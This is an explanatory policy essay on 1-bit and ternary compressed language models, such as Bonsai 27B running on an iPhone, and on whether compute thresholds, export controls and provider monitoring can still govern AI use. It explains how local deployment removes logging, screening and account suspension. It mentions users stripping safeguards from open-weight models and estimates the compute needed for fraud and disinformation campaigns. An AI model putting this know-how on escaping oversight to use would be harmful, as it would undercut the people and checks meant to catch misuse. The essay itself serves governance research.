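# Low-bit language models on phones and personal computers: who can run them and who can control their use

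## What it takes to run a language model on a phone

A low-bit language model stores each of its learned numbers in about two bits or fewer, instead of the usual sixteen. This compression lets a fairly large model run on a laptop or a high-end phone, without any company's servers. In July 2026 PrismML, a company that grew out of a team of Caltech researchers, released a model with 27 billion learned numbers that fits in the memory of an iPhone 17 Pro. In *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, PrismML describes it as the first model of its class to run on a phone.

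Companies and governments have so far done much of their supervision of AI in the data centres where developers train models and on the servers through which people use them. Once trained, a model on a phone needs neither. How much this changes who can run such models and who can control their use depends partly on how much memory a phone can spare and how fast it can read that memory.

### Weights, tokens and where a model runs

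A language model is a program that continues text. It stores what it has learned in its weights (or parameters), billions of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model predicts text well. The model processes text in tokens, units that average roughly three quarters of an English word. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The model uses nearly all of its weights to produce each token, then adds that token to the text before producing the next. A 300-word answer takes about 400 passes through the weights.

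Most people know language models as hosted models, which run on a provider's servers and send responses over the internet. A local model runs on hardware its user controls, so the user needs a copy of the weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. A company can also host an open-weight model, so open-weight models are not always local. PrismML publishes the weights of Bonsai 27B and has also offered developers a free hosted preview.

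PrismML made Bonsai by compressing Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The compression method, called quantization, saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits than they had in training. A sixteen-bit weight can take 65,536 values, a four-bit weight sixteen, and a one-bit weight only two. Surprisingly, a model can still work with one-bit weights, though it loses some ability.

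### Fitting 27 billion weights into six gigabytes

A model's size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At 16 bits, 27 billion weights take 54 GB, more than four times the memory of a 12 GB iPhone. At exactly 4 bits, they would take 13.5 GB.

Real "4-bit" builds are larger than that. A widely used build of Qwen3.6 27B takes 17.6 GB, an average of 5.2 bits per weight, according to PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, a model page on Hugging Face, where developers share model files. A four-bit code only picks out one of sixteen steps, so the file must also store scale factors that record how large the steps are in each small block of weights. In Q4_K, the common format behind such builds, these scale factors alone raise the average to 4.5 bits per weight. The rest of the excess comes from storing the layers most sensitive to rounding at five, six or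 eight bits.

Every weight in the language network of PrismML's 1-bit model is −1 or +1, which takes one bit. Each group of 128 weights also shares a 16-bit scale factor, which adds 16/128, or 0.125, bits per weight. At 1.125 bits per weight, 27 billion weights take 3.8 GB. PrismML gives the size as 3.9 GB because the exact count is 27.3 billion and a few small parts stay at higher precision.

The ternary model also allows zero. A choice among three values carries log₂3, or about 1.585, bits of information, so with the same scale factors the theoretical minimum is 1.71 bits per weight, or about 5.8 GB. PrismML's current software stores each value in a two-bit slot and leaves one of the slot's four codes unused, so in practice the model takes 2.125 bits per weight, or 7.2 GB. Tighter packing is possible because five ternary values have 243 possible combinations, which fit into the 256 codes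 of a single byte. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, calculate that this layout uses 1.75 bits per weight for Bonsai 27B, including scale factors, which is just under 6 GB.

PrismML reports that a single app on a 12 GB iPhone can use only about half the memory, or 6 GB, because the operating system and other software need the rest. The current ternary file is too big for that, and even with tight packing it would leave almost no room for anything else. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* announced a successor in September 2026, a ternary model with an effective 1.76 bits per weight, but its stated size of 5.9 GB would also leave almost no room. Of these builds, only the 1-bit model is suitable for phones, and the ternary ones are better suited to laptops.

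The weights also have to share those six gigabytes with the model's working data. A model stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far, to avoid recomputing them for each new token. This store, called the KV cache after the "keys" and "values" it holds, grows with the length of the text. Other working data takes about 1.3 GB more. Using MLX, the Apple software library on which the iPhone version runs, PrismML measured peak memory use of 5.9 GB with 4,000 tokens of text and 6.3 GB with 10,000. The Hugging Face user squ0sh re-posted these measurements with a copy of the model in *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit*.

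With an ordinary cache, the memory budget runs out at around 5,000 or 6,000 tokens, perhaps 4,000 words of conversation and documents together. Quantizing the cache to 4 bits as well makes it about four times smaller, so the phone could hold roughly 20,000 tokens. Both limits are this high because only 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.6 27B keep a cache that grows with the text. If all of them did, the cache would take four times the space. The model can in principle handle 262,000 tokens, far more than a phone with this much memory can hold.

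### Why memory limits the speed of writing

To write one token, the processor has to fetch practically every weight from memory, and it does very little arithmetic with each. It spends most of its time waiting. The speed of writing therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second, and there is a simple ceiling:

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

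Georganas and colleagues at Intel also rely on the fact that, when a model serves one user, the time per token rises with the number of bits per weight. A provider's server gets around this limit by answering many users together, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each of them, but a phone with one user can't do this.

PrismML took its phone measurements on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. Notebookcheck's *Apple A19 Pro* lists that generation's memory at 9.6 billion transfers a second, and MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Chip Leak Indicates Major GPU and Memory Bandwidth Improvements* (2026) gives the width of each transfer as 64 bits, or 8 bytes, for a total of 76.8 GB per second. (Notebookcheck prints 75.8, which looks like a slip and changes little.) Dividing 76.8 GB per second by the 1-bit model's size, 3.9 GB, gives a ceiling of just under 20 tokens per second.

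The table below does the same sum for the other builds. Their speeds are hypothetical, since none of them fits on the phone.

| Build of the 27-billion-weight model | Bits per weight as stored | Size | Fits in about 6 GB | Ceiling at 76.8 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 54 GB | No | 1.4 tokens per second |
| "4-bit" | 5.2 | 17.6 GB | No | 4.4 tokens per second |
| Ternary | 2.125 | 7.2 GB | No | 10.7 tokens per second |
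| 1-bit | 1.125 | 3.9 GB | Yes | 19.7 tokens per second |

PrismML's *1-bit Bonsai 27B* reports a measured speed of 11 tokens per second, a little over half the ceiling. Heat cannot account for much of the gap, because the phone generated 11.0 tokens per second when cold and 10.8 in a continuous run. The model card that squ0sh re-posted nevertheless describes text generation on the phone as limited by heat. A small part of the shortfall comes from MLX, which stores a redundant second number for every group of weights. This raises the amount of data to read to 4.2 GB and lowers the ceiling to about 18 tokens per second.

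Much of the remainder probably comes from unpacking the weights, which a processor has to do before it can calculate with them. PrismML's laptop results support this. The 1-bit file is 1.85 times smaller than the ternary one, so it would run 1.85 times as fast if speed depended only on bandwidth. On three Apple laptop chips, it ran between 1.4 and 1.7 times as fast. Georganas and colleagues also tested a machine with plenty of bandwidth for its eight processor cores, and a smaller file ran no faster on it because unpacking had become the bottleneck. *Bonsai 27B*, a note on a personal website, mentions several users who got no more speed from low-bit files than from an ordinary 4-bit build. The bandwidth formula is best treated as an upper limit on speed, and it becomes less reliable as the weights get smaller.

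Newer phones raise that limit. According to Apple (2026), the iPhone 18 Pro, which went on sale in September 2026, has 50 percent more memory bandwidth than its predecessor. Apple gave no absolute figure, but that would be about 115 GB per second. MacRumors reported a leak that the memory connection had been widened from 64 to 96 bits, which would produce the same 50 percent increase. At that bandwidth, the ceiling for the 1-bit model would be nearly 30 tokens per second. If the new phone reaches the same fraction of its ceiling as the old one, it would generate about 16 tokens per second.

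Eleven tokens per second is about eight words per second, which is faster than most people read. That speed is comfortable for short answers, but less so when the model reasons at length before answering, as it did in PrismML's benchmarks. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning would take about 15 minutes and, at PrismML's estimate of 672 tokens per 1 percent of charge, use about 15 percent of the battery. A full charge would last for about 67,000 tokens, or less than two hours of continuous generation. The phone processes prompts faster, at 111 tokens per second, because it can handle many prompt tokens in each pass through the weights, but a 4,000-token document still takes over half a minute. On a laptop with Apple's M5 Pro chip, the same model generates 44 tokens per second. A phone is therefore fast enough for conversation with a 27-billion-weight model, but a computer that is plugged in is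 better suited to long unattended jobs.

### Who can exercise control between the chip and the user

Several parties handle Bonsai 27B before a user can type a question into it on a phone, and at each stage someone can refuse, set conditions or monitor what happens.

The first stage is the supply of **training chips**. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training text, and inference takes two per weight for every token written. Training a model of 27 billion weights on, for illustration, 30 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, while writing one token takes 54 billion. The training run uses as much computation as writing some 90 trillion tokens, which would take the iPhone about a quarter of a million years. Training therefore needs a data centre even when inference does not. Whoever makes, exports or rents out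 the chips still has some control over who trains large models, including those that run locally.

Compute governance is policy that steers AI through the chips and data centres it needs. These physical things are easier to control than model weights, which anyone can copy, because few companies can make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. A government can restrict chip exports, ask cloud companies to report their largest customers, or require developers to test a model or notify a regulator if training exceeds a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The threshold is based on the number of operations used in training, regardless of the size of the finished file. PrismML compressed Alibaba's model from 54 GB to 3.9 GB, but this did not reduce the computation Alibaba had used to train the original. Providers with millions of users also need data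 centres to run their models after training, but running a model locally moves inference onto devices that people already own.

The next point of control is **the release of the weights**. If a developer keeps them private, nobody outside can run the model locally unless the weights leak or someone steals them. Alibaba published Qwen3.6 27B, and PrismML published compressed versions of it under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files for any purpose. A developer cannot undo a release. Hugging Face's counter showed 509,093 downloads in a month for PrismML's main ternary file, and if PrismML deleted its pages, copies such as squ0sh's would still be there. Running a model locally depends on the developer's decision to release it, and makes that decision more consequential, because the people who can use a released model now include those with nothing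 better than a good phone.

**Hosting** is the stage at which a company can see what people do with a model. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can log requests, screen them automatically and suspend the accounts of people who break its rules. These practices make up provider monitoring. A provider can also change a model, withdraw it from everyone at once, or limit how much people use it. Apple, for example, sets daily limits on AI features that rely on its servers.

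Running a model locally removes this point of control. The user's prompts don't have to leave the device, there is no account to suspend, and nobody can recall a version that turns out to have a dangerous flaw. But anyone who uses the same model through someone else's server is as visible to that provider as before.

Running a model on a phone also depends on **the app store and the operating system**. On an iPhone, Bonsai 27B runs through an app called Locally AI and needs an iPhone 17 Pro or Pro Max, according to the personal website's note on the model. Apple can reject or remove apps from its store, and its operating system enforces the six-gigabyte limit. Apple has similar control over its own assistant, Siri AI, which it does not offer to children under 13 and did not include in the iPhone software it launched in the European Union in September. Apple may also come to supply low-bit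 models itself. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* mentions reports that Apple is testing PrismML's technology.

Platform owners keep some control over models that run locally, and that control is strongest on phones. On a Windows, Mac or Linux computer, a user can download the weights and start the model with a few typed commands, without going through an app store. A web page may also let users bypass the store. PrismML's *Bonsai 27B* collection on Hugging Face includes a version of the 1-bit model that runs inside a browser on the user's own graphics processor. However, a demonstration on a computer does not show whether a phone's browser would let a web page use several gigabytes of memory.

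The last point is **the user's device**. Its owner decides what to install, what instructions to give the model and whether to alter the weights. The manufacturer's earlier choices, such as the amount and speed of the memory, currently determine which phones can run a 27-billion-weight model. A manufacturer could in principle also build in hardware or software that checks what a model is doing. But an ordinary phone or laptop treats the model like any other program, and only the user is in a position to watch it.

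## The case that control through computing power is losing its grip

Since 2024, several researchers have argued that policies built around large amounts of computing power will miss a growing share of harmful AI use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the falling amount of computation needed for a given ability as the most widely discussed structural threat to such policies. At its strongest, the argument is a chain of five premises:

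1. Governments use computing power to decide which AI systems to supervise. This is a matter of record. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips.
2. Abilities that once needed a large model keep moving into small ones. This is empirical, and researchers have measured it in several ways.
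3. Small models run on hardware that nobody restricts or monitors. This is also empirical, and Bonsai 27B on an iPhone is a working example.
4. Some serious harms need only a fixed level of ability, so a person who wants to cause them doesn't have to keep up with the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given time. This is partly empirical and partly a judgement about which harms matter most.
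5. Lowering the limits until they covered small models would hit legitimate users at least as hard as wrongdoers. How much computation each group needs is an empirical question, but how much disruption is acceptable is not.

If all five are true, some harmful uses escape any policy that works through computing power. This conclusion does not apply to harms that only the strongest models make possible.

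### Origins in 2024

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) shaped much of the early argument in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that more training computation means more risk, a relationship Hooker called "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Small models had begun to beat much larger ones. On a public leaderboard, the best models with under 13 billion weights rose from an average score of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

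Part of that improvement came from training small models for longer. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon 180B. Falcon has 22 times as many weights, but at six operations per weight per token, its training took only about five times as much computation. The smaller size matters to someone with a laptop, but a regulator who counts training operations has lost less control than the difference in size suggests.

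Hooker also objected that a count of training operations leaves out what happens after training, and that it applies to one model at a time, although developers often combine several models and tools into a more capable system. She proposed a threshold that moves each year with the models released, and a risk index based on several measures. A moving threshold would not catch small models by itself, because it would rise with the frontier, but the index might catch them.

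Edward Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, contrasted two pictures of AI. In the one he called "Big Compute", few companies can afford to build powerful models, and training computation roughly predicts what a model can do. Kembery thought five developments were undermining this picture, though he had doubts about several of them:

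- Small models. Developers need less computation for a given ability, and quantization is one of the methods that help. Progress could still run into unknown ceilings.
- Hidden models. A model may escape notice because it falls below a threshold, because its developer fails to report it, or because it comes from another jurisdiction. Wide use would make it more likely that regulators notice.
- Augmented models. Users can add abilities through better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which is a small amount of further training. Kembery cites an estimate that some of these techniques are worth 5 to 20 times more training computation, at under 1 percent of the cost.
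- Decentralized processes. People could pool scattered computers instead of renting from a large provider. In 2024 this was marginal. One marketplace, Akash, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while a mid-tier AI company might own 5,400.
- Open-weight models. Users can strip out their safeguards, though Kembery also credits these models with real benefits for research and for smaller developers.

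Bonsai 27B, a compressed open-weight model, combines at least two of these. In Kembery's extreme scenario, dangerous abilities become so easy to obtain that governments would have to regulate almost every device with the computing power of a smartphone, which he considered impossible. A capable model on a phone amounts to this scenario only if it is also good enough to do serious harm.

### How fast ability moves into small models

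Prateek Puri makes the most detailed empirical case in *Small models, big threats* (2026). Puri, who works at the American policy research institute RAND, collected scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six benchmarks. For each date, he took all the models that had passed a given average and found the size below which the smallest quarter of them fell. For an average of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year. Meta's smaller Llama models also caught up with the larger ones, until all sizes scored around 45 percent.

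The tenfold figure probably covers a year that ended around March 2025, when burtenshaw of Hugging Face announced that the leaderboard had closed, although Puri's paper dates from January 2026. A score of 35 percent was also modest, given that the best model on the leaderboard scored 52 percent. And because the measure depends on which models people upload, many small models tuned to the tests would lower it without being any more useful. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks.

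Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates, with similar reservations, that the cost of reaching a fixed ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Models trained on a larger model's output (distillation) tend to do especially well on benchmarks but be more brittle elsewhere. Below some size, a model probably can't be a strong general agent, however good its training.

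There is a theoretical reason to expect small models to catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared a developer on a fixed budget with one whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls as a power of the effective computation C behind it, so the gap between the two developers is:

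loss gap = A × C(small)^−α − A × C(large)^−α

Here A and α are constants, with α about 0.155. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap first widens and then closes. It peaks after a little over three years with these figures, but after about ten with an older estimate of α, so the timing of the peak is much less certain than the overall pattern of widening and closing.

Someone who only wants to run a model can catch up faster. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, the same money runs a model ten times larger, which takes about a hundred times the computation to train in the most efficient way. A phone owner is in this position because Alibaba paid for the training, but a phone's memory does not grow when hosted models get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap to the best models had narrowed sharply for models at a fixed price. For models with a fixed number of weights,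 the gap seemed constant or even growing, though they called the data inconclusive.

For a model on a phone, the comparison by number of weights is more relevant. Low-bit compression matters for this comparison because the same memory holds 14 times as many weights at 1.125 bits per weight as at 16 bits. Neither comparison includes this effect.

### When a fixed level of ability is enough

Small models may become good enough for a particular purpose even if they never match the best ones. Chess engines, for example, keep improving with more computation, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans doesn't need a stronger engine.

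*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this observation. It compares two developers whose effective computation grows exponentially at different rates, and examines whether the difference in their performance eventually disappears. It always does if performance is measured by something with a ceiling, such as a test score or a win rate against humans. Without a ceiling, the difference disappears only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, an extremely slow rate, where C is effective computation. The length of task a model can complete has no ceiling, and on this measure the better-funded developer keeps a lead.

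Better models increase some harms only up to a ceiling. Once a model can reliably help automate a fraud, for instance, a better one may add little. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restrictions on computing power delay such harms. The delay could be long, since the gap can widen for years before it closes. They also name aspects of misuse that may have no ceiling, including the number of targets, the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to an active defender. The premise about fixed ability therefore holds for only some harms, and an attacker facing a well-equipped defender may need a strong model for as long as the defender has one.

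### What a harmful campaign would need

Puri estimated the computation needed for four kinds of abuse: e-mail fraud, automated political disinformation, scams using cloned voices, and fabricated intimate images of the kind used for extortion. He based the scale of each on reported cases and divided the work into text, image and audio tasks. He measured what such tasks require on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2017, and ran simulations with varying model sizes, message lengths and durations. He multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for missing steps, such as background research or long reasoning, and divided the lower ones by ten to allow for more efficient software.

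For each campaign, most of the estimated range fell within the calculation speed and memory bandwidth of a single V100 or a single Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip. Neither chip was under export control. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed the highest estimates.

His comparison does not include memory capacity. He measured the models at 16 bits per weight. At that precision, the largest models in his range, with 30 billion weights, take 60 GB, but a V100 has at most 32 GB. Low-bit compression would remove that obstacle by reducing such a model to little more than 4 GB.

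A rough estimate from PrismML's speed measurements suggests that a phone or laptop could write enough text for even the largest disinformation campaign in Puri's range, which consists of 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each. An iPhone writing 11 tokens per second would finish in ten and a half days, less than the two weeks or more that Puri allows. If reasoning and research raised the total tenfold, the phone would take three and a half months, but a laptop writing 44 tokens per second would take 26 days.

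The text's effect is much less certain. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models under 30 billion weights are good enough to carry out these campaigns, though he expects them to be soon if they aren't already. He cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group. There is little evidence from real attacks because victims and investigators rarely disclose which model the attackers used. His clearest example of harm from a small model is a 2019 app that made fake nude images, but it did not use a language model. The study shows that the need for computing power would not stop such campaigns, and does not show that small models make them succeed.

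Puri argues that even if limits on computing power keep campaigns small, small campaigns can matter. He cites a network of automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum, but he says only that people think it influenced the result, so the example is weak evidence. He grants that such limits help against mass surveillance and swarms of drones, where scale directly increases the harm.

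He points out that every model he considered falls below the EU threshold, in reply to those who think existing rules suffice. He also cites surveys in which many companies lack the money or expertise to protect themselves, though others expect them to do so out of self-interest.

### Why lower limits would catch ordinary work

If the limits are too high, governments could lower them. Puri tested this idea by estimating the computation behind five ordinary uses of AI. His inputs don't support his reported finding that each use needs more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. The table compares his estimates for ordinary work with those for the two text-based campaigns, calculated from his ranges at two operations per weight for each token written.

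| Task | Computation, in trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a day's e-mail for 1,000 employees | 100 to 1,000 |
| Fraudulent e-mail campaign | 1,000 to 750,000 |
| Disinformation campaign | 10,000 to 600,000 |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car, four hours | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
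| Training a recommendation system once | 1 million to 10 million |

Two of the ordinary uses need less computation than the disinformation campaign, but the ranges overlap so much that no limit could separate ordinary uses from harmful ones. A cap low enough to stop the smallest disinformation campaign would also stop the protein research and the recommendation system. (Puri's figure for e-mail screening contains a mistake. His inputs multiply to 10 million tokens, not 800,000, and correcting this would raise the estimate to about 10,000 trillion operations.)

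Current thresholds are also far above this scale. The largest disinformation campaign in the table takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 17 million times fewer than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The thresholds count operations used in training, but the campaigns use inference, so a government would have to meter how people use their computers to detect them.

Lowering the training thresholds would at least bring smaller models under supervision during training. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the current threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, which could strain regulators even without a lower threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends thresholds but describes them as one tool among many.

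### Gains that come after release

The newest part of the argument concerns thresholds and also the tests for dangerous abilities that developers run before releasing a model. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can learn less and less from such tests about what a model will be able to do when other people use it. They describe three ways users can raise a model's ability without changing its basic training: using more computation for each answer, building a system of tools and instructions around the model, or giving it access to something the developer never had, such as classified data.

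In one example, a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by writing many candidate solutions and repeatedly combining them into better ones. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if extra inference can lift a model from below a computing-power threshold to the level of models above it, a corrected threshold would have to depend on how people use the model, which is much harder to regulate.

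However, making up for ten times less training takes about 25 times more inference, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The gains from extra inference also level off, and larger models get more out of each extra token on hard tasks.

Twenty-five times a 10,000-token answer is 250,000 tokens, which would take an iPhone more than six hours and almost four full battery charges. The laptop would need about an hour and a half. Extra inference is therefore practical for someone who can leave a computer running overnight, but mostly impractical on a phone. Tools and instructions need far less computation, and once someone has worked out a good set, others can copy it freely.

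Goemans and colleagues address the objection that the underlying model still limits what tools can achieve. They admit that many of the best-known successes with tools used frontier or near-frontier models, but argue that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level stays with the leading companies. They want other forms of supervision alongside model testing, including rules for the organisations that provide AI and monitoring of cloud computing for signs of misuse. Neither would reach someone running an open-weight model on a private laptop, and Goemans and colleagues note that rules for organisations don't work well for open-weight models. Some of the protections they recommend lie outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and would work the same way wherever the model runs.

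## The case that large computing clusters still decide what matters

Supporters of compute governance can accept most of the argument about small models and still think governments should concentrate on large clusters of thousands of chips working together. They never proposed controlling phones. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use "AI chips" to mean only high-end data-centre chips. They recommend leaving consumer hardware alone, partly to protect privacy, and concede that controls on computing power cannot reliably reach the devices that run small models.

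People who think large computing clusters still decide what matters argue that general models gain new abilities as developers train them with more computation, so new dangers are likely to appear first in the largest training runs. They add that a model tends to have more effect, good or bad, the more people use it, and that serving millions of people takes many chips.

Sastry and colleagues doubt that a government could find every copy of a finished model, because a copy needs little hardware to run and anyone can pass it on. They conclude that the government must also supervise development, when the work still needs a large cluster. On this view, the fact that Bonsai 27B runs on a phone is a reason to watch training more closely.

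### Why a cluster is easier to govern than a phone

Developers need computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest of these inputs to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. These four properties describe a large cluster well, but they are much less useful for governing a phone that runs a finished model.

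A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a large building, industrial cooling and a permit for the power supply. Satellite images reveal most such buildings, although they don't show what the computers inside are doing, and an owner could hide a cluster underground. A phone that empties its battery in under two hours draws about ten watts, and nobody can tell from the outside whether it is running a language model or a game.

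Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. A cloud company can cut off a customer, and a government can order it to do so. On a phone, the user holds the chip. Nobody can withhold published weights either, because they are very easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues compare this difficulty with the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

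A phone's computing power is as easy to measure as a cluster's, but the measurement is of little use to a regulator, because a limit low enough to cover one phone would cover nearly everybody's. In 2023 a US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. An iPhone performs about 6 × 10¹² operations per second when processing a prompt with Bonsai 27B, so it would take some 17 million phones to match such a cluster.

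The supply chain for phone chips is concentrated too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the iPhone's processor, had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. But Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were less than 1 percent of advanced chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A government can restrict these AI chips without affecting most buyers, which it could not do with phone processors.

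Sastry and colleagues also rate the trained model on the same properties. They rate it low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability, and high on supply chain concentration because few organisations can produce such a model. The medium rating for excludability is too high for a model like Bonsai, whose weights anyone can download.

They already expected phones to contain chips for running AI, and noted that developers can often compress a large model to run on more kinds of hardware. They wrote that compute governance would be less effective for small deployments, especially when the weights are public, but they did not expect such devices to run the most powerful models. They also warned that consumer hardware and AI hardware might become harder to tell apart, in which case governments would have to rely more on other tools.

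### Wider access and a moving frontier

Cheaper AI does not necessarily reduce the leaders' advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model of training. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for each dollar of training computation:

performance = algorithmic efficiency (hardware price performance (dollars spent))

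Hardware price performance is how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency is how much performance those operations produce. Both improve over time. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Such improvements make a given ability cheaper, so more people can use it (the access effect). They also increase the ability that any given budget can buy, including the largest budgets (the performance effect).

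A made-up example shows how the two effects work together. Suppose a model gains one point of performance each time spending multiplied by efficiency grows tenfold, and efficiency grows tenfold at each step. A leading company spends $1 billion on training, a smaller firm $10 million and an individual $100,000. A new ability appears at 10 points.

| Step | Leading company | Smaller firm | Individual | Cost of reaching 10 points |
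|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 5 | $10 billion |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 | $1 billion |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 8 | $10 million |
| 5 | 14 | 12 | 10 | $100,000 |

The individual gains the ability four steps after the leading company does. By then the company has 14 points and still leads by four, as it did at the start. If the ability is dangerous, those four steps are the time available to prepare for its spread. Pilz and colleagues call this time the "critical period" and want governments to use it, for instance by requiring the leading developers to test their models and share what they find.

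The lead disappears if performance has a ceiling. With a ceiling of 12 points, the smaller firm would catch up at step 5 and the individual at step 7. Pilz and colleagues thus allowed for the kind of harm that Fogelson and colleagues later analysed, in which a better model eventually adds little. But Pilz and colleagues expected most leaders to stay ahead, partly because the largest companies were increasing their spending faster than others.

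The example also assumes that people use only models they have trained themselves. If the leading company published its weights at step 1, the individual would go from 6 points to 10 immediately, without paying for any training, and the critical period would disappear. Pilz and colleagues therefore advise developers to give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers. Alibaba's release of Qwen3.6 27B gave anyone with a suitable computer a model they had not paid to train, and PrismML's compression extended this to people with a suitable phone.

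Pilz and colleagues modelled training, but compression has similar effects on inference, and data centres can use it too. On a phone, Bonsai's 1-bit format fits 27 billion weights into 3.9 GB, which would hold only about 2 billion at 16 bits each. The same format would raise the capacity of a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, such as the H100, from 40 billion weights to about 570 billion. Both gain by the same factor, so the data-centre chip still holds about 20 times as many weights as the phone.

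In practice, though, the phone gains more from compression. Without it, the phone cannot run a 27-billion-weight model, while the H100 can. If a company hosts the model on one H100 chip, the 1-bit version increases the memory left for users' conversations from 26 GB to 76 GB. That might let three times as many people share the chip, which is a useful saving but doesn't give any of them a more capable model.

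The company would need a larger model to use the extra room for more ability, and compression does not reduce the cost of training one. Smaller weights also speed up a server less than a personal device, because the server already uses each reading of the weights to serve many users. Low-bit inference therefore has a strong access effect and a weaker performance effect, so it favours the owners of large clusters less than the general model predicts. These owners gain most if they can use cheaper inference to produce better answers.

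### If ability depends on computing power at each use

A model can often give a better answer if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much computation on a task as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers what would happen if most further progress came from using more computation each time a model is run. In one scenario, training stays at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, while computation per task grows a hundredfold.

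A free copy of the weights would then be worth less, and stealing them would be less attractive, because whoever held them would still have to pay for inference, by far the largest cost. Earlier in 2025, Ord wrote in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that such a shift would lower the importance of open-weight models. By October he had softened this to "somewhat lower".

The argument is strongest for people who need a model all day or want to serve many users. Ord makes an exception for someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. This person can use a lot of computation on a handful of questions, even if a home computer takes days to answer each one. Inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough for this, and some of those have public weights. The exception matters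 a lot because the misuse governments most want to prevent may involve few questions and a patient user.

To illustrate his warning about training thresholds, Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. By using 10,000 times more inference, it performs like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, far above the threshold.

The 10,000-fold figure is only a rough guide. Ord cites research in which ten times more inference improved performance as much as three to ten times more training. At those rates, making up for a thousandfold difference in training would take from 1,000 to about 2 million times more inference. Extra inference helps most on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The gains also often level off after a few orders of magnitude, so a small model with unlimited time is not equivalent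 to a large one.

Ord's analysis only partly supports the defenders of large clusters. It implies that chips matter more, but they don't all have to be in one place, because companies can spread inference over many smaller sites, whereas a developer usually trains a model in a single large data centre. Ord expects this to weaken customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls. He would still keep training thresholds in some form, since heavily trained models also improve with more inference. One possible change is to add a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length.

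Goemans and colleagues examine how cloud companies might watch for misuse if inference becomes more important. A company could check customers' identities, screen some of their activity automatically, or look for unusual surges in computing use. Combining these signals would work best, but each has problems. Customers who rent hardware to run their own models are hard to screen without invading their privacy, and heavy inference may become too common to stand out. The commercial, technical and legal obstacles still need thorough study.

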